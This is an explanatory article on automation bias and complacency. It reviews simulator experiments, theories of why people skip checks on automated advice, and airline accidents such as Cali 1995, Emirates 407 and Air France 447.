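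A different team has since produced a similar result with pilots. In the study of emergency landings by Zhang and colleagues, eight professional pilots used each version of the system, and one scenario contained a trap. On a flight from Egypt to Hamburg, a power failure closes the destination airport about an hour before landing. The AI recommends Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternative, but it doesn't account for traffic, and Hanover is filling up because every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land. The researchers had told the pilots that the system ignored anything not shown in its table.

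Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 from a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the AI could only make this mistake more common. A two-sided test gives about 0.04. They estimate that recommendations made the mistake six times as likely, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

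Warning highlights may also contribute to the problem, even without a recommendation. Four of the eight pilots who saw only highlights also chose Hanover without considering traffic, though the difference from the group with no AI could easily be chance. The system had marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red. Pilots without the highlights mostly dismissed these as unimportant. Some pilots who saw the highlights thought the same but found the red hard to ignore.

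Another scenario in the study shows why a comparison group matters. A passenger has a heart attack on the way from Tenerife to Munich, and the AI recommends landing at Casablanca. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. The researchers had expected pilots to resist the recommendation, because a focus group of four pilots had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. If the researchers had tested only pilots with recommendations, they would have seen eight out of eight follow advice that the focus group had rejected, and might have mistaken this for automation bias.

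The table below compares the experiments, including the 1994 flight-planning study.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the bad advice | Made the same choice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine-fire checklist, 1992 | Pilots | 75% | 25% |
| Route between two storms, 1994 | Airline pilots | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| False fire alert, 1998 | Airline pilots | Nearly all | Not tested |
| Monitoring task, 1999 | Students | 65% of occasions | Almost never |
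| Monitoring task, repeated | Students, alone or in pairs | 54% of occasions | Not tested |
| Diversion to Hanover, 2024 | Professional pilots | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The rates come from different situations, so they are not estimates of one underlying quantity. A pilot deciding whether an engine is really on fire has seconds or minutes and a great deal to lose by waiting, while the pilots bound for Hamburg had no particular time pressure. In every experiment with a comparison group, people with the bad advice made the mistake more often than people without it.

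### Would people check more carefully if it mattered?

Students earning course credit lose nothing by missing a gauge, which may inflate the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this idea. It covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the nine that found bias recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers earn more by finishing quickly. Experts doing realistic tasks sometimes showed bias too, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

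The pilots' rates in the table are about as high as the students', although on that reasoning they should have been far lower. This may be because a simulator removes the danger for professionals too, so they have less reason to check. The pilots may also have faced harder cases. In the student task, the right answer was always visible on another part of the screen, but the pilots considering Hanover had to think of a problem that no display showed.

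The effort of checking seems to matter even when the sample is large. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the aviation research alongside a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The experiment was large enough that sample size is not a concern, but labelling data is very different from flying an aircraft.

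*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) reports an experiment at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in which researchers fed false GPS signals to a simulated Cessna 172 flown by student pilots. They recorded how quickly the pilots reacted and how they coped. This test is harder in one respect than giving pilots a wrong recommendation, which they can check against the map. A false GPS position makes the moving map wrong too, so the pilot has to turn to radio beacons or the view outside.

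The other large difference from airline flying is that the machines failed far more often. In the 1999 experiment, the aid was silent or wrong 12 times in a little over an hour. It is hard to know which way this distorts the results. Frequent failures give people practice in catching them, so pilots who have seen a warning system work correctly for ten years might be even more likely to follow it when it goes wrong. But a real crew has two people, long training and its own survival at stake, which might make it less likely to follow wrong advice.

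The number of accidents depends on both how often the advice is wrong and how often people follow wrong advice. If a fire warning were false on one flight in a million and every crew obeyed it, ten million flights would produce 10 needless engine shutdowns. If it were false ten times as often and only half the crews obeyed, there would be 50. A simulator experiment can estimate how often crews obey a false warning, but not how often warnings are false on real flights, because the experimenter decides when to give a false one.

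## Why do trained people rely on advice they could check?

The best-supported explanation is that a working aid draws people's attention away from the evidence. When researchers recorded what people looked at before following wrong advice, some had skipped part of the evidence and others had opened all of it but apparently not taken it in. Few people seem to notice the contradiction and side with the computer anyway. Psychologists have also suggested, with some support, that people want to save effort, believe the computer is more capable than they are, or share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague. A more basic objection is that it may be sensible to check a reliable machine only rarely.

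### Effort, ability and responsibility

If people skip checks to save effort, they should check less when checking is harder. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, a warning light came on, and the student had to find the cause and send the right repair order.

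Forty-two of the students had an aid that diagnosed the fault. One version gave only the diagnosis, another also listed what to do, and the most automated version carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. To verify a diagnosis, students had to click on tank levels, flow readings or graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The software logged every click, so the researchers could compare what each student opened with what they needed to open to verify the diagnosis.

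The easiest faults took two readings to verify, and students opened 97.6 percent of what they needed. The hardest took two readings and two test adjustments to the system, and students completed 91.1 percent of those steps. On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid skipped more steps than the others did, usually reading the displays but leaving out the adjustments. So extra effort did reduce checking, but only modestly. Over two hours, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential and kept opening the essential ones, which looks more like efficient use of effort than laziness.

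The evidence that people credit the computer with superior ability is mixed. Students in the monitoring experiment that Skitka reported to NASA underestimated the aid's accuracy on average. But students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate committed more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (roughly 0.6), while those who thought it often gave bad advice committed fewer. Skitka writes in her summary that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table show the opposite.

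Errors were also more common among students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. The students answered after the task, so this attitude may have led to the errors, or they may have described the aid that way because they had just relied on it for an hour.

The idea that a computer can act like a colleague draws on research into social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard in a group. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In her own follow-up, 48 students worked alone with the aid and 96 worked in pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. Social loafing could explain why a second person didn't help, but the second student also had a stack of multiplication problems to do and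 may have been busy. The result also doesn't show that working with a computer makes people try less hard, as working with other people does.

### Where the attention goes

Whether people check automated advice depends heavily on what else they have to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation in which they tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low through four half-hour sessions for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

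*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review of this research by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), reports that people detected 33 percent of automation failures when reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to monitor, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied.

That last result shows that the failures weren't hard to see and that half an hour of watching wasn't enough by itself to make people miss them. People with other work to do had apparently learned that they could check the systems less often. An aid whose performance kept changing gave them a reason to keep checking.

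Failures were frequent in that experiment, unlike in an airliner. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to airline conditions by testing an automated system that failed only once in a session. People with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who were only monitoring, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

If people shift their attention to other tasks, though, they should do those tasks better, and the evidence for this is mixed. Students in Skitka's study tracked their target no better with an aid than without one. Manzey and colleagues gave students two side tasks. Those with the most automated aid soon got better at remembering to record the carbon dioxide level every minute, but students with an aid responded no faster to an icon that appeared at random.

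Young and Stanton argue in *Attention and automation* that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have little to do, so automation can leave them with less attention instead of freeing it for other tasks. But people who only monitored in the 1993 experiment presumably had the lightest workload, and they caught almost every failure. Half an hour may be too short for the shrinkage to show. For now, the 1993 result is better evidence that competing tasks cause missed failures than that light workloads do.

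### Not looking, or looking and discounting

Designers need to know whether people who follow wrong advice overlooked the contrary evidence or saw it and discounted it. A more prominent gauge would help a pilot who overlooks the reading, but would do little for one who sees it and still trusts the computer.

Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios that showed every participant both sources. In one, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engined aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

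Students mostly followed the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference for the computer when both sources were equally reliable. Skitka found no overall preference for the computer when 69 students imagined a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about oil pressure, or when 61 imagined a similar disagreement in a nuclear power plant. She concluded that people in her monitoring experiments probably made commission errors because they failed to look.

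This evidence is indirect because the students had no time limit and were given each source's reliability in print, which made it much easier to weigh the sources sensibly than it is in a cockpit. The average also hides individual differences. In the aircraft scenario, students fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Personality tests did little to explain who leaned which way. One trait was significant in each scenario, but it was a different trait each time, which could easily happen by chance when researchers test ten or more.

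Some commission errors that look like deference to a computer may instead reflect a preference for acting on a warning. In the car and power plant scenarios, one source recommended stopping or shutting down and the other implied that nothing was wrong. Students tended to follow the source that called for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In Skitka's monitoring experiments, and in the false engine-fire alert that nearly all the pilots obeyed, the source that called for action was the computer.

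This preference can be reasonable, although Skitka calls it a bias. Suppose a reactor is as likely to be overheating as not. A computer that is right 80 percent of the time reports that it is overheating, while gauges that are right 90 percent of the time indicate that it isn't. If their errors are independent, the odds of overheating are (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.44 to 1, a 31 percent chance. The gauges are probably right, but few people would keep a reactor running at a 31 percent risk of releasing radioactivity.

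The click records from Manzey and colleagues' experiment provide more direct evidence. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working without one, 13 identified the fault correctly. Seven of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings needed to see that it was wrong. The other 11 accepted it despite having opened all of those readings.

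In earlier studies with the same simulation, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not verified it properly. Missing checks could explain those errors, but not the errors of the 11 students who had looked at everything. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it did not slow down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without noticing the contradiction. But a student who noticed it and quickly dismissed it might have kept the same pace.

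They therefore ran a follow-up with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked everything, and four had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it.

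Three of the four students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much lower, but they would have seen a normal flow if the aid had been right. The pilots made a similar error when they remembered signs of an engine fire that never existed. The students were questioned much sooner than the pilots, and the log shows that they had opened the reading, so they were not covering for a skipped check. It is still unclear whether they misread the number or misremembered it moments later.

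Only one in 11 discounted the evidence, but the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as about 41 percent. The simulation also made discounting difficult, because a reading either matched the diagnosis or plainly contradicted it. The pilots planning a route to San Antonio in 1994 had to judge an uncertain forecast, and several examined an alternative but held it to a stricter standard than the computer's route. People may discount evidence more often when it is uncertain.

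### How success might wear checking down

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review combines complacency and automation bias in one model centred on attention. How much attention people give to the evidence depends on the person, the aid and the situation, including how reliable the aid has been and what else needs doing. If they give it too little, they check incompletely or look without taking things in. The aid is usually right, so they learn that they can safely save the effort, and next time they check a little less. Other researchers have called this "learned carelessness". When the aid fails and people notice, they check more.

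Years of correct alerts could make experienced pilots more likely to accept an alert without checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices.

The loop does not require a careless attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation made of simple connected units that reproduced the basic complacency effect and the difference between constant and varying reliability. A model built to fit known results is weak evidence that people work the same way, but it makes the loop more plausible.

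In a follow-up, Manzey and colleagues tested both directions of the loop. They asked students to rate their trust in the aid before each half-hour block. Trust rose as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. In a group that saw the aid fail at the start, trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Those students also checked more thoroughly for the rest of the session, opening 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent among students who had seen no failure.

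The evidence that success reduces checking is much weaker. Students who had seen no failure trusted the aid more over time, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not significantly decline. They were also no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of success. Six of 22 accepted one after five correct diagnoses, compared with three of 22 after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but the loop predicts more acceptances after the longer run, not fewer.

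The loop may need months or years to have much effect, and laboratory experiments with students don't last that long. The first experiment also gave some support to this half of the loop, because students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. Skipping them saved time and did no harm while the aid and the essential readings were accurate, but in an aircraft with a faulty sensor, the optional reading might be the one that reveals the fault.

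### When is it rational not to check?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, challenged the assumption behind all of these explanations, that people ought to check more than they do. An operator with many displays cannot watch them all continuously. The best strategy is to look at each one as often as its chance of failing and the harm a missed failure would do justify, which for a very reliable system means rarely. An operator who follows this strategy perfectly will still miss some failures. According to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, calling such a person complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the design may be at fault.

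The argument can be put as a formula. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays when

(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that *d* is 0.9, *L* is 10,000 and *c* is 5. If the aid is right 999 times in 1,000, a check prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 9, which is more than *c*. If the aid is right 9,999 times in 10,000, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.9, which is less than *c*. The break-even point is one error in 1,800 uses.

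Over 10,000 uses of the more reliable aid, checking every time costs 50,000 and saves about 9,000 on average. Someone who never checks comes out about 41,000 ahead, but will more likely than not suffer at least one error. An investigator of that error will find that the operator ignored a gauge in plain view and may well call it complacency, even though never checking was the right policy on these figures.

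Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, go further and treat complacency as a folk concept that explains nothing. They object that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. The explanation is circular, because the evidence that a crew missed a failure out of complacency is that they missed it. No observation could prove such an account wrong, and people can stretch it to cover almost anything. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, reports that when British rail investigators classified accidents and near misses involving track workers, "complacency and over familiarity" applied to 75 percent of them, so the category does little to distinguish one accident from another.

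How far the rationality argument excuses pilots depends on the stakes and the burden of checking. With the more reliable aid, checking is worthwhile again once the loss exceeds about 56,000, or roughly 11,000 times the burden of a check. An airliner crash is easily that much worse than spending a few seconds looking at the engine gauges. So the argument is weak for a pilot about to shut down an engine, if there is time to look. It is much stronger for the hundreds of routine outputs on a flight, because looking at one display means not looking at another. It is also strong when the check itself is dangerous, as it can be when a ground proximity alarm sounds in cloud.

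The formula also requires people to know *r*, which they can't easily learn from experience. An aid that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 37 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance. So a pilot who has seen 1,000 correct outputs can't confidently tell which aid they have, even though, on the figures above, only the less reliable one is worth checking.

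Checking inattentively also changes the calculation, because it lowers *d*. If an inattentive check catches only 40 percent of errors, checking the less reliable aid brings an average benefit of 4 for an effort of 5. It would then be better to check properly or not at all, since an inattentive check takes nearly as much effort as a proper one and gives little protection.

### Measuring checks against a norm

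Moray and Inagaki's argument also suggests that a fairer way to identify complacency is to decide in advance how much checking a task requires, then compare that with how much people do. Manzey and colleagues did this by working out which readings and adjustments would verify each diagnosis, then using their click records to measure the share that each student completed. Students who skipped a necessary reading fell short of the norm even if the diagnosis was correct, and anyone who opened everything but still accepted a wrong diagnosis did not count as complacent.

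This measure answers much of Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint because it is specific, doesn't depend on whether anything went wrong, and can provide evidence against the explanation it was meant to test. It did so in the first experiment, where complacency in this sense could account for only seven of the 18 errors.

The experiment only partly answers the objection that skipping checks can be rational, because it compared students with a standard of full verification rather than with the amount of checking that would have been worth their time. The aid misdiagnosed one of 19 faults. Students took 21 to 29 seconds on average to read a diagnosis, check it and send a repair order. If checking took 15 of those seconds, verifying all 19 diagnoses took nearly five minutes, while a wrong repair order might have added a minute or two of work. Students who never checked could therefore have saved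 time overall. All the students received €70 regardless of performance.

The researchers had told the students to check, and in a real capsule a wrong repair could kill people, so it was reasonable to expect full verification in the simulated job. To show that people check too little by their own standards, an experimenter would have to penalize participants for both errors and checks, tell them how reliable the aid is, and compare their checking with the best policy under those conditions.

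Flight recorders preserve what a crew said and what the aircraft did, but accident investigators normally cannot tell from them which gauges the pilots looked at or whether they took in what they saw.

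## Which airline accidents involved misplaced reliance on automation?

Investigators have cited reliance on automation in airline accidents since the 1980s, but few of those accidents are clear cases of automation bias. The closest match is a takeoff from Melbourne in 2009, when the pilots used speeds and an engine setting that their laptop had calculated for a much lighter aircraft. More often, the crew gave the computer the wrong instruction or did not notice what the computer was doing. The table lists the main cases, with the description that seems to fit each best.

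| Accident | Deaths | What the automation did | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | 269 | Held a compass heading instead of following the route | Automation complacency |
| China Airlines 006, 1985 | 0 | Hid a loss of engine power until it reached its limit | Automation complacency |
| American 965, Cali, 1995 | 159 | Turned towards a beacon that a pilot had selected by mistake | Unchecked entry, then too much reliance on the computer |
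| Überlingen collision, 2002 | 71 | Gave correct advice, which one crew did not follow | Disuse, under unclear rules |
| Turkish 1951, Amsterdam, 2009 | 9 | Cut engine power because of a faulty altimeter | Automation complacency or "automation surprise" |
| Emirates 407, Melbourne, 2009 | 0 | Calculated takeoff settings from a wrong weight | Commission error |
| Air France 447, Atlantic, 2009 | 228 | Displayed misleading steering commands at intervals | Possible commission error |
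| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading | Design failure |

The two accidents of the 1980s are early examples of poor monitoring. Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, drifted steadily north of its route and into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, concluded in 1993 that the autopilot had probably held a constant heading instead of following the navigation computer, and that the crew had not noticed for about five hours. China Airlines flight 006, also a 747, dived after its autopilot had compensated for a failing engine. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Both accidents are better described as automation complacency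 than automation bias, because no computer gave either crew wrong advice.

### Cali, 1995

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali in Colombia. The airport is in a long, narrow valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet. The flight had left nearly two hours late, and when the controller offered a different runway the crew could approach from the north, they accepted. This left them little time to prepare. The new approach began at a radio beacon called Tulua and ended near another called Rozo, just before the runway.

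The approach chart labelled the Rozo beacon with the letter R. According to Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation, one of the pilots typed R into the flight management system (FMS), which displayed a list of 12 beacons with the nearest at the top. The pilot chose the first, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, 132 miles to the east-northeast.

Rozo was not on the list. The Colombian government had assigned the letter R to both beacons, but the FMS database could not hold two beacons in one country under the same identifier. The company that compiled the database had given the letter to the beacon at the larger city. The crew did not know that a pilot had to type all four letters to call up Rozo.

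The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending. The pilots could have caught the mistake before they confirmed the entry. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the map display showed a dashed white line pointing off its edge to the east-northeast, while the airport lay to the south. American required its pilots to verify the coordinates of such an entry and get the other pilot's approval before confirming it, but the crew did neither.

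More than a minute later, both pilots realised that they were off course and turned right, back towards the runway. By then a mountain ridge was in the way. When the ground proximity alarm sounded, they applied full power within two seconds but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that they had raised to descend faster. The aircraft hit the ridge about 13 seconds after the alarm. Four of the 163 people aboard survived.

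Selecting Romeo doesn't fit the definition of automation bias well, because the FMS was carrying out a pilot's instruction rather than advising the crew. Aeronautica Civil considered it logical to assume that the first beacon on the list was the right one. Failing to check the entry is closer to automation bias, but the investigators attributed that failure mainly to the crew's self-imposed hurry.

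The term fits the next few minutes better. The crew navigated almost entirely by the computer's map, which did not show mountains, and when the map confused them, they kept trying to sort it out with the FMS. Half a minute before the alarm, the captain was still trying to find Tulua on the FMS, although the aircraft had already passed it. Earlier in the descent he had told the FMS to fly "direct to" Cali, which removed both Tulua and Rozo from the displayed route, according to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*. Investigators found no sign that either pilot looked at the paper chart of the area, which gave the heights of the surrounding peaks.

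The captain's persistence with the FMS was understandable. Pilots had learned from training that an FMS either works or fails completely. This one was plainly working, so he had reason to think the problem was in how he was using it. On an ordinary flight, a few more key presses would usually have cleared up the confusion.

A Thai Airways Airbus had crashed in much the same way near Kathmandu in 1992, flying into a mountain while both pilots were trying to work out their position using the FMS. American Airlines had used that accident in its training, and the Cali crew had probably studied it.

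Aeronautica Civil's list of probable causes included the crew's "inadequate use of automation" and their failure to return to basic radio navigation when the FMS became confusing. It named the deleted beacons and the mismatch between the chart and the database as contributing factors. The investigators therefore blamed both the crew's use of the computer and its design, and the evidence supports both findings.

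### Melbourne, 2009

Before every takeoff, an airline crew uses the aircraft's weight to calculate how much engine power to use and at what speed to raise the nose. Crews often use less than full power when the runway is long enough, so if they underestimate the weight, the aircraft will accelerate too slowly and they will try to raise the nose at too low a speed.

On 20 March 2009, the crew of Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340 leaving Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people aboard, did this calculation on a laptop. The first officer meant to enter 362.9 tonnes but typed 262.9, most likely because he hit the 2 key instead of the 3 beside it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced what happened to the number afterwards in the ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011). At least three checks could have caught it:

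- **Comparing the weights.** The captain had to compare the laptop's weight aloud with the one in the aircraft's own flight management system, which was correct. The first officer was busy confirming the departure route by radio, other people were talking in and around the cockpit, and the comparison never took place.
- **Reading the weights back.** A few minutes later, the first officer read both weights aloud. He had copied the laptop's figure onto the flight plan as 262.9. He read it as 326.9, immediately changed this to 362.9, and altered the written 2 to a 3, thinking that he had copied it wrongly.
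- **Comparing a reference speed.** The last check used the "green dot" speed, which depends mainly on weight. The laptop had calculated 225 knots and the aircraft's system 265. The procedure allowed a difference of no more than two knots. The captain had read out 225 less than a minute and a half earlier. When he heard 265 he hesitated, then said yes.

The last check was easily sensitive enough. Speeds of this kind rise roughly with the square root of the weight, so the correct green dot speed should have been about

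225 × √(361.9 ÷ 262.9) = 264 knots,

which is almost exactly what the aircraft's system displayed. By the same rule, two knots correspond to about five tonnes. The check could have revealed an error one-twentieth the size of this one. The ATSB suggests that the captain expected any discrepancy to be in the last digit, and both numbers ended in 5.

During the takeoff, the captain called for the first officer to raise the nose, but the aircraft barely responded and its tail struck the runway. The captain commanded full power, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway before lifting off a few seconds later. It hit a light and several antennas, then returned to land safely after burning off or dumping enough fuel.

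None of the four pilots in the cockpit had noticed the weak acceleration. No instrument showed them how fast the aircraft should be accelerating, and they had little basis for judging it by feel. In the previous two months, they had flown takeoffs at weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, so 262.9 tonnes looked normal. The crew said performance figures had become "just numbers".

The pilots made a commission error by acting on wrong output even though another display contradicted it. The captain told investigators that in his experience the laptop's figures were "always right", and the ATSB concluded that the crew's trust made them less critical of the results.

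But trust in the laptop only partly explains the error. The correct weight also came from a computer, so the pilots were not favouring a machine over their own judgement or an older instrument. They also carried out at least two of the checks without taking in what the numbers meant, much like the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment who opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The ATSB gave the most emphasis to distraction and people's tendency to see the number they expect. Being late doesn't explain the error, because the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early.

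The laptop may also have contributed because it gave pilots less of a feel for what the answer should be. Instead of calculating from charts and tables, they typed in some numbers and copied out others. The accident can't show whether a crew using charts would have done better, since a pilot can also look up the wrong weight in a table. Serious errors in takeoff figures occurred across airlines and aircraft types, and one of them destroyed a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax in 2004, killing its crew of seven.

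### Amsterdam, 2009

Three weeks before the Melbourne accident, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people aboard the Boeing 737 died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

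The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left-hand one showed −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, uses the left-hand altimeter unless that altimeter detects a fault in itself, and it had not. The autothrottle therefore reduced the engines to idle, as it normally does below 27 feet, just before touchdown. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and kept following the path to the runway by raising the nose further as the aircraft slowed.

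The pilots had several signs of trouble. The word "RETARD" appeared on their displays when the autothrottle changed mode. At 750 feet the speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash, and the artificial horizon showed the nose much too high. They did not respond until the stall warning went off at 460 feet. Assuming a typical rate of descent, that was about 25 seconds after the speed first fell below 144 knots.

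The first officer then pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still connected, pulled the throttles back to idle. The pilots selected full power nine seconds after the warning began, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover.

The crew missed the change of mode partly because they expected reduced power. FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* explains that the aircraft had joined the final approach late and had to descend steeply to reach the proper path. A working autothrottle would probably have reduced power then too. The crew were also still going through the landing checklist. Airline rules required them to break off the approach if they had not finished it by 1,000 feet.

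The Dutch Safety Board found that the pilots could not have known that the autothrottle was using the faulty height, because neither their manuals nor their training explained this. The Board still named their failure to monitor airspeed and nose angle as a cause, along with the altimeter fault and the mishandled recovery. The pilots didn't need to know why the engines were at idle to notice that the aircraft was too slow.

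In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board, Dekker (2009) calls the accident an "automation surprise", in which a machine does something that its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain. Dekker found that the airline's training and its pilots' compliance with procedures at least matched the industry standard. He objected that, after the crash, the manufacturer in effect told crews to "mistrust their machine and to stare harder at it", advice that left in place a design in which one bad altimeter could cut engine power. The *New York Times* reported in 2020 that the Board had played down criticism of Boeing, including Dekker's, after objections from the American side.

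The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. In *Models of Automation surprise*, De Boer and Dekker contrast a model that measures an individual's thinking against a norm with a "sensemaking" model of how people interpret events as they unfold. Under the first model, these pilots can fairly be called complacent because they didn't watch the airspeed on final approach, as airline pilots should. An investigator using the second would instead ask why everything seemed normal to three qualified people at once.

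Automation bias is the wrong name on either view, because the autothrottle changed the power setting itself and never recommended anything. The pilots did not notice the effect. Complacency describes what they failed to do but doesn't explain why, and Dekker is right that telling the next crew to pay more attention would have been a weak remedy for a faulty design. His account is less convincing about the airspeed, which remained visible and correct throughout.

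In 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco, and three passengers died. Its speed had dropped to about 103 knots, more than 30 below the target, while the autothrottle was in a mode that did not control speed. No equipment had failed. The NTSB thought that the pilots' poor monitoring of airspeed probably resulted from expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. In 2021 Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737 with 62 people aboard, crashed into the Java Sea. Its autothrottle had reduced the power of one engine but not the other, and the crew did not correct the imbalance before the aircraft rolled out of control. Indonesian investigators suggested in 2022 that complacency about automation had reduced the crew's monitoring.

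### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the computers received conflicting speeds, the autopilot and the automatic control of engine power disconnected. The pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. He kept pulling back for most of the descent.

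The pilots could still have relied too much on automation after it returned control to them, because the flight director's steering commands kept reappearing. These commands were displayed as bars, which disappeared when the computers rejected the airspeed data and came back whenever the readings briefly agreed. After they came back, the bars no longer guided the pilot to hold the original altitude, and at times they called for a climb.

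France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the bars may have led the crew to believe their actions were correct. If the pilot was following the bars, he made a commission error despite strong evidence against their advice. A stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the altimeter soon showed the aircraft falling fast.

Some of that evidence was misleading too. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. Lowering the nose was the right action, but when the pilot did so, the speed rose enough to restart the warning. Raising it again silenced the warning.

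Nobody can establish whether the pilot followed the flight director bars. He first pulled back on the controls before they indicated a climb, so they don't explain how the climb began. The crew never carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which required them to switch the flight director off, but leaving it on doesn't prove that the pilot was using it. The flight recorder did not store the position of the bars, so the BEA had to reconstruct it and recommended that recorders store it in future.

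### When the computer was right, and when the crew did not know about it

Just before midnight on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, who was working alone, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb. The copilot pointed this out, but the crew followed the controller's instruction and kept descending. The 757's pilots also descended, following a command from their own TCAS. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

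If the Tupolev crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. This was disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's terms, although the crew did not particularly distrust TCAS. They had two conflicting instructions and followed the one from the human controller. German investigators found that the international rules on which instruction to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the more important safeguard and TCAS as an addition to it.

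The accident counts against the idea of curing automation bias by teaching people to put human judgement first, because the Tupolev crew did roughly that. They also had no time to check. The two TCAS units had coordinated their advice, and the controller could not see it.

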